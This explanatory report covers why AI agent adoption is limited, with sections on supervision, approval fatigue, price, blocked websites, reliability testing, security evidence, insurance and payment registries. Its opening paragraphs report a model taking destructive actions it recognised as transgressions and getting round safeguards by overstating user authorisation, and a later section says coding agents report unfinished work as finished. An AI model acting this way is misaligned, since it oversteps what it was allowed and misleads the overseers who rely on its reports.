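Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also gives mixed results. It rates both models as better aligned than other developers' models, but Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that Mythos 5 represents these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This is some of the most direct evidence of knowing disobedience, although it depends on interpretability methods that are still developing.

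In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models. It is also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept a claim of authorisation that it can't verify. In an office, it might send fewer emails to hotels it was told not to contact, but be more likely to trust messages such as "the finance director has approved this".

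Anthropic also monitors how its staff use Mythos 5.1. It found that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If a completion is a single response and a long office task takes 300 of them, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 3% of tasks, assuming the cases were independent. The true share is probably lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and several cases may fall within one task, although any cases the monitoring missed would raise it.

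## Is it errors and insecurity that hold adoption back?

Errors and poor security are much of the reason people supervise agents closely, but they have less effect on how many people and companies use agents. Price, websites that block agents and the effort of reorganising work also slow adoption, and would do so even if agents never failed.

The amount of unsupervised work depends on three quantities:

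unsupervised work = number of users × tasks each user delegates × share of those tasks that run unsupervised.

An obstacle may affect only one aspect of adoption. A high price, for example, can reduce the number of tasks people give to agents. Fear of theft may stop users from leaving an agent alone with a bank account without changing the number of users.

### Who uses agents

Large companies are taking up agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. At organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% of respondents reported scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Only about 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the function where it was most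 common. The survey counts any agent that can plan and carry out several steps, so some of these agents never operate a screen. A company that is scaling agents may also still supervise every one.

Errors and insecurity alone can't easily explain the gap between large and small organisations, because both can buy the same agents. Agents also became much better at short desktop tasks during that year, yet adoption by smaller organisations hardly changed. Large companies may cope better with an agent's errors, since they can pay people to check its work and restrict its access. They also have more departments where they can start using agents. But these advantages come from money and organisation. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the survey's authors, thinks the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change, though McKinsey sells advice on this.

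Use also varies with national income. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites studies of Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity that all found more use in countries with higher GDP per person. One of these studies found that people in knowledge-intensive occupations account for most use of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Wages and prices are a more obvious reason for the difference between countries than errors are, since an agent that saves an hour of work is worth more where wages are higher. Agents may also make more errors in some languages than in others.

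### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on supervision, most of them from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A "turn" in the table starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure, late 2025 to early 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds |
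| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | From under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months |
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% by the 750th session |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |

Experienced users let the agent act more freely but also stop it more often. Anthropic infers that these users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. The tool probably works well for people who stay for 750 sessions, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from less satisfied users leaving rather than from growing trust.

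Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only reason for the growth. Anthropic compares these turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that the two figures measure different things.

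That comparison is weak evidence that users are too cautious, because few of them would accept a 50% failure rate. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon is between about 15 seconds and four minutes of human work, depending on the curve used to estimate it. Users who check on the model often may be judging its reliability correctly.

Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code provides some support for the idea that wide unsupervised use depends on reliability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

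The pattern differs among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In a sample of almost a million tool calls, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Fear of errors alone would not explain this, because it would lead people to watch the hardest tasks most closely. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. So the effort of supervising may lead some people to leave an agent alone before it has proved reliable.

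Only 0.8% of the sampled calls seemed irreversible, but the chance of at least one grows over a long task. If irreversible actions occurred at random, an agent making 100 calls would take at least one in about 55% of its tasks. In practice they probably cluster in certain tasks, such as sending emails to customers. Claude itself judged which calls were irreversible, and it could see only part of each customer's system.

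Most other obstacles to using agents are absent at OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of the coding agent Codex, describes the company as an unusually favourable place for agents because staff have no limit on how much AI they use, know the latest models well, share tips and have the organisation's backing. Even so, by October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents finished only 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. Cost and unfamiliarity can't explain much of the help the other tasks needed. However, research is harder to specify than an expense claim, and staff may sometimes step in because they want to rather than because the agent has failed.

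### Do people read what they approve?

Approval prompts protect only the users who read them. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so people who switch to full automatic approval have decided in advance to skip every prompt. Experienced users do this in more than 40% of sessions, which is good evidence that many people find the prompts not worth their time. It doesn't show how carefully they read the prompts they still answer by hand.

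Users can be expected to read approval requests carelessly, because harmful ones are rare and careful reading takes time. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and reading a request properly takes ten seconds. The user would then spend nearly three hours reading for each harmful request, which would appear about once every 20 working days. At $30 an hour, that reading costs about $83. For a user who would notice the problem only half the time, careful reading is worth the money only if a harmful request would cost more than about $167.

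By this reasoning, a user can sensibly stop reading prompts about expense categories but should keep reading prompts about large payments. Because the prompts look alike, a user who has formed a habit of clicking "yes" may approve a large payment without reading the prompt. Each harmless prompt strengthens that habit, which is another reason to reserve prompts for serious actions.

Fatigue also makes it harder to interpret the number of people who approve or auto-approve an agent's actions. Someone might approve because they trust the agent or because they are tired of answering approval requests.

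### What people say they would allow

Consumers say they are wary of agents. Thales, which sells identity and security software, commissioned a survey of 14,300 consumers in 13 countries in January and February 2026 and published the results in its *Digital Trust Index* (2026). The table shows the share who would be happy for an "AI helper" to do each task for them online.

| Task | Share of consumers |
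|---|---|
| Cancel unused subscriptions | 34% |
| Switch to cheaper deals | 32% |
| Buy an item when it falls to a set price | 25% |
| Reorder regular deliveries | 15% |
| Read emails and reply to them | 13% |
| Move money between bank accounts | 7% |

People's answers probably reflect both how risky a task seems and how useful they find it. Security Affairs' *The AI Trust Paradox* concludes that people accept AI where little is at stake and object where money, travel or purchases are involved, and the low figures for email and bank transfers fit this. But buying an item at a set price is more popular than reordering a regular delivery, even though reordering seems at least as safe. The three most popular tasks all save the consumer money.

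Many consumers who worry about AI helpers are also willing to use them. In the same survey, 77% were worried about AI helpers acting for them, yet 63% would be happy for one to do something. Only 23% weren't worried, so at least 40% of consumers must have been both worried and willing.

Stated reluctance is therefore a poor guide to what people will do. Survey respondents are asked to consider the risk without being offered any benefit in return, and many have probably never used an agent. Claude Code users became more willing to let the agent act after seeing it work, though they are an unusual group. People are also bad at predicting what their own organisations will do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

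Conversely, a popular product does not prove that people have overcome their worries. Meta's agent Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in the United States and Canada in its first 12 days, which is less than 1% of the population. Even if people behaved exactly as they said they would in the survey, there would be more than enough willing users to account for those downloads.

### Price and speed

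About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including model fees, had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said the same of agents specifically. The limit applies most to organisations that already use AI heavily. Those that gain most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs limited their use of coding agents. Price therefore seems to restrict how much work organisations delegate more than whether they start.

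Price could matter more for short office tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on desktop tasks, it cost $5.60 in model fees per task and completed every feasible part of 77.7% of them, which works out to about $7.20 per completed task. An agent at that price would lose money on an expense claim that saves $6 of labour, even if nobody had to check it. A simple claim may need fewer steps and so cost less. A company could also choose a cheaper model, but that model may fail more often.

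Price and unreliability are therefore partly the same obstacle. A company can make an agent more reliable by paying for a second model to check its work or for several attempts at a task, and lower fees let it do more of this. Fees per unit of text have fallen, but Michael Chui, another author of the McKinsey survey, says the amount of text that models process has grown faster.

Slowness annoys users, but less often than mistakes or missing information. People who interrupted Claude Code did so to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* recounts an older test in which the news site TechCrunch asked Perplexity's shopping agent to buy toothpaste. The first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock,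 and a second purchase took eight hours. People were checking the orders behind the scenes, so the software may not have caused all of the delay.

An agent's speed matters most when someone has to watch it. An employee who has to watch an agent for forty minutes while it files a claim might as well file it by hand, but may not care how long the agent takes if it can be left alone. Better reliability would remove much of the objection that agents are slow, even if they became no faster.

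### Websites and businesses that refuse agents

Even an agent that never makes a mistake can't shop at a website that blocks it. The main legal test of such blocking is the lawsuit Amazon filed against Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. In March 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agent from the site while the case continued.

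The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, it was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under a federal computer-hacking law, because Perplexity's users, not Perplexity itself, had "accessed" Amazon. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

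Amazon then began to rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions of use those customers had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law.

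In the latest ruling, a California judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit against Perplexity but let Amazon proceed with its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case is not over, so the makers of shopping agents still don't know what they are allowed to do.

Some of Amazon's objections concern trustworthiness. It says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Other objections would apply even to a perfectly secure agent. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, and Perplexity says Amazon's real concern is that agents don't look at advertisements. A shop that earns money from what people see while browsing has a reason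 to refuse even trustworthy agents.

Other businesses refuse agents too. One Meta employee who asked Muse to call an insurance company reported that the company repeatedly hung up after recognising that the caller was an AI. A user would think the agent had failed, although it may have made no error.

### Usability and demand

Some people don't know how to use an agent well. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes tests of Operator and a rival agent, Manus, with people who had never used an agent. Participants were generous to both agents even when tasks failed, perhaps because the experience was new. But many were unsure what the agents could do, how much detail to put in a request and what to do while the agent worked. Some wrote very detailed requests to try to keep the agent on track.

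Both products have since changed or been replaced, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that unclear requests still cause failures. A product that helps people explain what they want could therefore make agents more reliable without a better model. This makes usability part of the reliability condition, as well as a competing explanation for limited adoption.

Lack of demand is a less convincing explanation. Most consumers in Thales' survey would give an agent at least one task, and Muse topped the US download charts. Demand may still be weak for some tasks, such as buying concert tickets, that people can already do easily themselves.

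*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) tests several explanations for why agent use differs between occupations, using agent configuration files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Better-paid occupations used agents more, which is consistent with people delegating more when their time is worth more. But use was more strongly associated with whether current AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks than with its wages or education.

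This supports the view that agents' capabilities limit their use. It doesn't separate reliability from capability, because a tool may be able to do a task but not consistently, and it doesn't address security. People who configure agents on GitHub are also more technical than most office workers.

### Why coding agents spread despite their errors

Coding agents are the most obvious challenge to the claim that agents must become reliable before they can be widely used. According to a later analysis by Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's earlier sample. Yet coding agents still make mistakes and often report unfinished work as finished.

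Their spread is compatible with the claim if programmers can tolerate more errors than other users. Programmers often can, because automated tests catch many errors and version control, which keeps every earlier state of the code, lets them undo changes. Undoing changes reduces the loss from an error, so an agent needs a lower success rate before it makes sense to skip checking its work. Easy checking makes even an unreliable agent worth using, provided its work is checked.

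Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, a check catches every failure, and a person does the failed tasks by hand. If the task is writing code that would otherwise take $50 of labour, and a check costs $1, using the agent saves 0.6 × $50 − $1, or $29 per task on average. If the task is filing an expense claim that would otherwise take $6 of labour, and a check costs $5, using the agent loses $1.40 per task on average, even though it fails no more often.

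Coding agents may also be popular because they are better at their work. METR's 2025 comparison of fields found much longer time horizons for software than for visual computer use. Programmers also built these tools and were comfortable with them from the start. The spread of coding agents therefore can't show how much of their success comes from lower requirements and how much from better performance.

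Coding agents spread widely while people were still supervising much of their work, so their adoption is stronger evidence that people will use an imperfect agent than that they will leave it unsupervised. The median Claude Code turn lasts less than a minute, and many users interrupt the agent when it goes wrong.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 interviews with deployment teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that companies using agents make them reliable through the design of the whole system rather than through advances in algorithms. A company that automates expense claims could, for example, let the agent fill in only a few fixed fields and have ordinary software check that the receipts add up to the total. The agent would do less, but it could do that part unsupervised sooner.

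### Consumer agents and security

Consumer agents cast doubt on the idea that agents must be secure before they are widely used. Meta's Muse agent can send emails, make purchases and book travel. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, less than two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and after researchers had repeatedly shown that web pages can hijack agents. In Anthropic's July figures, Meta's Muse Spark model resisted prompt injection far less well than Claude Opus 5, though the Muse agent may run on a newer model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, spread earlier in the year despite known security problems.

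Gulf News' *Meta tests humans to handle some calls* reports that millions of people have downloaded Muse, so insecurity didn't stop them from trying an agent. The downloads don't show what those people let it do, though. Someone might ask Muse to find a hairdresser but never connect it to an email account. The survey answers suggest that people do limit agents in this way, since few would let one reply to emails or move money. Vendors also restrict access, as Anthropic does with Claude Duet.

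Security concerns probably limit how much access people grant more than they limit how many people try the product. Figures for how many Muse users connect a mailbox or a payment card, and keep it connected, would test this directly.

Another explanation is that many users don't know about the risk. If so, the early popularity of such agents shows only that nothing has yet gone wrong for most people. A widespread theft could lead users to disconnect their accounts or delete the app, so security could hold back adoption later.

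### Meta's human callers

Meta's experience with phone calls suggests that reliability matters to vendors even when a product is popular. Its AI agent, Muse, can call US businesses to book a haircut, ask whether an item is in stock or get quotes from contractors. Reuters reported, based on internal posts, that Meta had also been testing human contractors to place some of the calls (The Business Times, *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*).

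Meta enabled the feature for about half of its employees, who could opt out. A vice-president wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for AI calls. Part of the difference may come from businesses that hang up on an AI, which a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily fix.

The human callers made trust a bigger problem. A user might give Muse personal details without realising that a contractor would see them. One employee warned that Meta was "one bug away" from leaking unnecessary information to callers. Another found that the contractor negotiating his internet bill had made a racist reference. The vice-president acknowledged that Meta should have made proper disclosures before the test and said it had "rolled back this feature" for now. Meta says it will release the feature to the public only when it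 is ready and users know about it.

Companies have used the same stopgap before. According to Shivam, Google said in 2019 that humans started about a quarter of the calls placed through Duplex, its phone-booking system, and that 15% of the calls the AI started needed human help. People were therefore involved in about 36% of calls. According to media reports, people did around 70% of the work for M, an assistant that Facebook tested a decade ago.

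A human fallback can make an agent useful before it is reliable enough to work alone. It also makes adoption figures harder to interpret, because a completed task may have needed help from a person whom the vendor paid and the user never saw.

### Strict gates or graded limits?

Use of agents seems to grow by degrees as they become more reliable and trustworthy, rather than staying low until they pass some threshold and then jumping. People adopted coding agents that still made many errors, and Claude Code users gave theirs more freedom gradually. People need to check an agent less as it becomes more reliable, and they can safely give it more access as it becomes harder to hijack.

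For a few actions, the limit is almost a ban. Only 7% of consumers would let an agent move money between their accounts, and some vendors don't offer this at any level of supervision. Modestly lower error rates would probably change little there, but they could make a big difference for sorting receipts or drafting a claim, where a person can correct most mistakes.

Errors and insecurity are also only part of the explanation. They are probably the main reason people don't leave agents alone with difficult or sensitive tasks, since supervision remained common at OpenAI, where price and habit mattered least. They explain much less about why small companies lag behind large ones, or why Muse can't shop on Amazon. The size of each effect is uncertain because none of this evidence comes from an experiment that changed only an agent's error rate or security and measured how closely people supervised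 it.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks a week that it wants an agent to do. Price and blocked websites rule out half of them, and the company trusts the agent to do 20% of the rest unsupervised, leaving 100 tasks. Removing the price and access problems would raise the number to 200. Making the agent good enough to do 80% of the remaining 500 tasks unsupervised would raise it to 400, and doing both would raise it to 800. Better agents would therefore have their full effect only where companies can also afford them and other businesses don't block them.

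## What evidence would show that an agent is ready?

A company can show that an agent is reliable by testing it many times on tasks like those it will do at work. If the agent files 299 expense claims in a row without an error, that is good evidence of a success rate of at least 99%. Showing that the agent is secure requires other kinds of evidence, because an attacker looks for whatever the tests left out.

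### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent fails at a rate f and its runs are independent. It then gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring this probability down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

An agent must complete 299 test runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%. More generally, if an agent completes n runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate f is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small.

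The test has to be longer if the agent fails even once. With up to k failures allowed, n must be large enough that

Σ C(n, i) × f^i × (1 − f)^(n − i) ≤ 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k.

| Success rate claimed | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

One failure makes the test almost 60% longer. The tester should decide in advance how many failures to allow, because extending the test after every failure gives a bad agent several chances to pass. If the developer repairs the fault, the count starts again, since the repair may have changed how the agent handles other tasks.

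At 40 minutes a task, 2,995 runs take about 2,000 agent-hours, so a hundred copies in parallel would finish in about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5.60 per task in Wang and colleagues' desktop tests. At that rate, the model fees would be about $17,000. Somebody also has to check whether each result is right, which would add about $15,000 at $5 a check.

A good agent can fail a test that requires 2,995 runs without an error. An agent with a true success rate of 99.9% has only a 5% chance of passing. To have an 80% chance, it could fail only about once in 13,400 runs.

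Rare, severe errors need to be counted separately. The agent in an earlier example sent $20,000 to the wrong account on one claim in 2,000. A test of 299 runs would miss that fault 86% of the time, and showing that such an error is rarer than one in 2,000 takes 5,990 runs without one. Making the worst errors impossible, for instance by capping payments, is usually easier than testing for them.

Testing soon becomes impractical as the required success rate rises. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) suggests that agents running critical infrastructure on their own will probably need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Showing 99.999% would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, or 200,000 agent-hours at 40 minutes per run.

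### Testing on the real work

These calculations apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. Suppose 2% of a company's hotel invoices are in a foreign currency, and its agent gets half of those wrong. The agent then fails on 1% of all invoices, but a test that uses only invoices in the local currency won't reveal these errors, however long it runs.

Repeating a few tasks many times adds little evidence that an agent's failure rate is low. Sixty tasks run five times each make 300 runs, but if the agent always passes or always fails a given task, only 60 of the results are independent. Zero failures would then support a failure rate below about 5%, not 1%. The repeats are still worth doing because they are the only way to measure pass^k.

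In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan advise companies to build their own tests from their own data. One way is to have the agent prepare every expense claim while an employee files it as usual, then compare the two versions. A company with 1,000 claims a year would collect 299 comparisons in under four months, but would need three years for 2,995. Using old claims is faster, as long as the tester hides the finished versions from the agent. A vendor could also pool results from many customers, though a customer with unusual invoices would learn less from them.

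The scoring has to be more accurate than the agent. If the scorer wrongly rejects one correct result in 500, a perfect agent will appear to fail about six times in 2,995 runs. Grading errors are already a problem at lower success rates. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that τ-bench made agents look overconfident because its answer key marked some correct solutions wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

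A test result also applies to the particular model, harness and permissions that were tested. In Qu and colleagues' study, for example, one model overstepped far more often in some harnesses than in others. Princeton University recommends repeating tests at regular intervals, because an update can make an agent more accurate but less consistent. Old results are still some evidence about a new version, since it probably shares many of the old one's strengths. But a company that relied on 2,995 clean runs can't assume that a new model would do as well. If possible, it should keep using the old version until the new one has passed testing.

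### What driverless cars can teach

Makers of driverless cars faced the same problem a decade ago. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula above, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

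Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take some 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before release. They recommended simulation, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

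Much of that evidence now exists. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out to about three crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

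This is strong evidence about serious injuries, which are common enough to count. It doesn't establish a lower death rate, because the comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo made the comparison itself, though it used crash reports that federal regulators require, peer-reviewed methods, and data that anyone can download. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

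Waymo expands in stages. In July it was preparing to remove the specialist from behind the wheel in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with only employees as passengers at first. In Houston it admitted people from a waiting list in February and everyone else in August. When it fitted its system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it put a specialist back on board.

An office could introduce an agent the same way. An employee would approve every claim at first. The agent would then file small claims alone for one department, and later for the whole company. If the office changed the agent's model or harness, it would return to the first stage.

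Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable. Waymo doesn't treat its crash statistics as proof of safety, but uses them after release to check whether the argument was right.

Agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, since a thousand copies can practise on dummy accounts without hurting anyone. But their failures are harder to detect, because an agent may report a failed task as finished, while a car crash is usually obvious. It is also harder to compare agents with people. Police records give a human crash rate for each city, but few companies know how often their employees misfile a claim.

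The most serious problem with comparing agents to driverless cars is attackers, who can study a system to find where it fails and share what they learn. Road hazards such as ice don't adapt in this way. A driverless car that has handled 271 million miles of traffic will probably meet similar traffic tomorrow, but an agent that has handled a million honest invoices may next meet one written to defeat it. Cars have attackers too, and Kalra and Paddock listed cyberattacks among the new risks, but a good crash record is poor evidence that a car can withstand them.

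### Why counting failures can't establish security

The rule of 3/n assumes that future tasks come from the same mixture as the test tasks. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the task. Adding a fixed set of attacks to the test doesn't solve this, because the attacker can look for a kind of attack that isn't in the set, as the targeted attack on Claude Code showed.

A tester therefore has to ask how much effort a successful attack takes and how much the attacker can gain from it.

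### What would count instead

The first useful evidence is an adaptive attack by people who don't work for the vendor. Their report should give the number of testers, hours and attempts, what the testers knew about the defences, and which version of the agent they attacked. A report of no successful attacks is weak evidence if the testers spent an afternoon, but much stronger if ten specialists spent a month. The testers' pay shouldn't depend on what they find, and the vendor shouldn't be able to withhold the findings.

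If the effort is stated, readers can compare it with the thief's reward. Suppose the ten specialists cost $150,000 and find nothing. A thief who could take at most $500 from a single company would be unlikely to spend that much. But if the same trick could take $500 from each of 10,000 companies, the thief would stand to gain $5 million, so the test would be much less reassuring for a widely used agent. It would then also matter how quickly the vendor can detect and block an attack.

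A second kind of evidence is that limits on the agent hold even if the model is completely fooled. A tester can check this by taking the model's place and issuing the agent's commands directly. Whatever damage the tester manages to do is the most a hijacker could do. This is ordinary software testing and doesn't require predicting how a model will react to a deceptive invoice.

According to The New Indian Express' *AI agents move closer to UPI payments as India builds authorisation framework*, businesses can use a ChatGPT plugin from the Indian payments company Paytm to look up transactions and refunds, but the plugin can't start a payment, issue a refund or move money. This limit prevents a hijacker from stealing money through the plugin, but they could still learn a shop's sales figures.

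The third kind of evidence comes from actual use. Low losses are informative only if attackers had something to gain, so a year without theft from agents that hold no money shows very little. Suppose 10,000 agents can each pay out up to $500, or $5 million in total, and thieves take $2,000 in a year. That is 0.04% of the money within their reach, and a company can compare the loss with the value of the labour saved.

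Loss figures are also useful only if someone is looking for losses. The Indian organisations in CERT-In's October advisory only learned that agents had entered their systems when the AI companies told them. One new attack can also end a year of low losses, so loss figures are most useful for agents whose access is capped.

### People fall for tricks too

Employees sometimes fall for phishing (fraud by deceptive messages), so an agent doesn't have to be impossible to fool if it is harder to fool than the employee it replaces. Many companies measure how susceptible their employees are by sending them fake phishing emails and counting how many click.

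A fair comparison would send the same messages to agents and employees and count the same outcome. An employee who clicks a link may still stop before typing a password, so a click is a less serious failure than an agent's completed transfer. The choice of messages also matters, because some instructions that would fool an agent, such as white text on a white background, are invisible to a person, while a threatening phone call from a supposed director may work only on a person.

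Even a fair test would leave out some differences, such as whether the agent replaces an employee or works alongside one. Suppose a fake invoice fools 5% of employees and 2% of agents. If the agent takes over the mailbox, the risk falls from 5% to 2%. If both read the mail and either can be fooled independently, the attacker has a 6.9% chance of fooling at least one (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). The agent makes the company safer only if it reduces the employee's exposure.

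Copies of one agent are also more likely than employees to fail together. A fake invoice sent to 1,000 employees would fool about 50, and some of the others might warn the company. The same invoice sent to 1,000 copies of one agent might fool none of them or nearly all.

An agent that does worse than employees on the same messages isn't ready. Because employees can miss fraud, companies require a second signature on large payments, or a phone call to a known number when a supplier changes its bank details. An agent that does slightly better than an employee would still need the same controls.

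### Standards and certificates

A buyer can't run all these tests for every agent, so it would help if somebody else set the method and checked the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started on the method. It has drafted voluntary guidance on running automated benchmarks, and its AI centre, CAISI, has asked for public advice on securing agents, warning that security problems could hold back adoption.

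Researchers at Princeton think NIST's existing security frameworks deal with attackers but don't fully cover damage caused by an agent's own inconsistency. They want evaluators to repeat and vary test runs, and to report the worst results as well as the average. They also ask for published transcripts, so that outsiders can look for wrong charges that the final score doesn't show. They suggest modeling thresholds on IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that requires a lower probability of failure where a failure would do more harm.

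NIST's draft deals with how to measure, so following it wouldn't by itself show that an agent is good enough to pay invoices. Private certification is another possibility, and AIUC-1 is one standard written for AI agents. How much a certificate shows depends on the tests behind it, so a buyer should find out which version of the agent the certifier tested, how hard its testers tried to attack the agent, and whether the certificate lapses when the model changes.

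### Insurance and liability

An insurer's price can be better evidence than a certificate, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. If it charges $300 a year to cover a single loss of $20,000, it presumably expects such a loss in fewer than 1.5% of years. The price is evidence about the agent only if the policy covers losses the agent causes. A policy might pay when a criminal breaks into an account but not when the company's own agent, using valid credentials, sends money to a criminal.

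An exclusion is harder to interpret. An insurer might exclude agents because it considers them dangerous, because it has no claims data from which to set a price, or because one attack could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers have more claims data for driverless cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers, and Waymo is preparing for London and Munich with the insurer Allianz Partners. Agents will need similar records before anyone can infer much about their safety from premiums.

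It also matters who pays when no insurer does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Princeton University cites the case as establishing that organisations are responsible for their agents' outputs. But the case concerned false information on a company's own website, and an agent that a customer sends to somebody else's website raises further questions.

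At a conference in October, Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, proposed one way to divide the blame (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*). If a customer gives an agent vague instructions without safeguards, the customer might bear the loss. If the customer's consent was clear and the agent went beyond it, the regulated company responsible for the agent might bear it. Prompt injection doesn't fit this division well, because a hijacked agent may pay a thief while staying within the limits the customer set.

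A vendor that promises to refund losses gives buyers some evidence of its confidence and a reason to keep testing. The promise is weaker evidence if it excludes losses caused by injected instructions or caps refunds at the subscription price.

### Reporting incidents

Rare failures become visible only when many users report them. Operators of driverless cars in the United States have to report even minor crashes, so outsiders can check Waymo's numbers. Researchers at Princeton University propose a reporting system for agents similar to aviation's, in which crews report mistakes anonymously. Each report would identify the kind of failure, such as inconsistent results or misplaced confidence, so that companies could learn from one another's accidents.

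Reports of failures don't give a failure rate unless vendors also publish how many tasks their agents attempted. Twenty wrong payments out of a thousand would be alarming, but twenty out of ten million would be reassuring. Even with that total, the rate would leave out failures that nobody noticed.

### India's registry of payment agents

India is trying to build several of these safeguards into UPI, a national payment system that handled 24.51 billion payments in August 2026. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, plans a Unified Agentic Protocol that would let agents make small, frequent payments, such as for groceries, without the user approving each one. NDTV Profit's *NPCI Plans Vetting System For AI-Driven UPI Transactions* cites a Reuters report that the protocol would include a national registry to identify, screen and verify the agents.

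The planned system would also limit damage. According to Republic World's *Government Reportedly Plans to Introduce Agentic AI-Powered Payments on UPI*, it would include spending limits, audit trails and identity checks. It is expected to build on an existing feature that sets aside money for later payments. Banks let users set aside up to 10,000 rupees (about $105) for up to 90 days. NPCI may revise that cap for agents, but if it stays, a hijacked agent could lose the user no more than the amount set aside.

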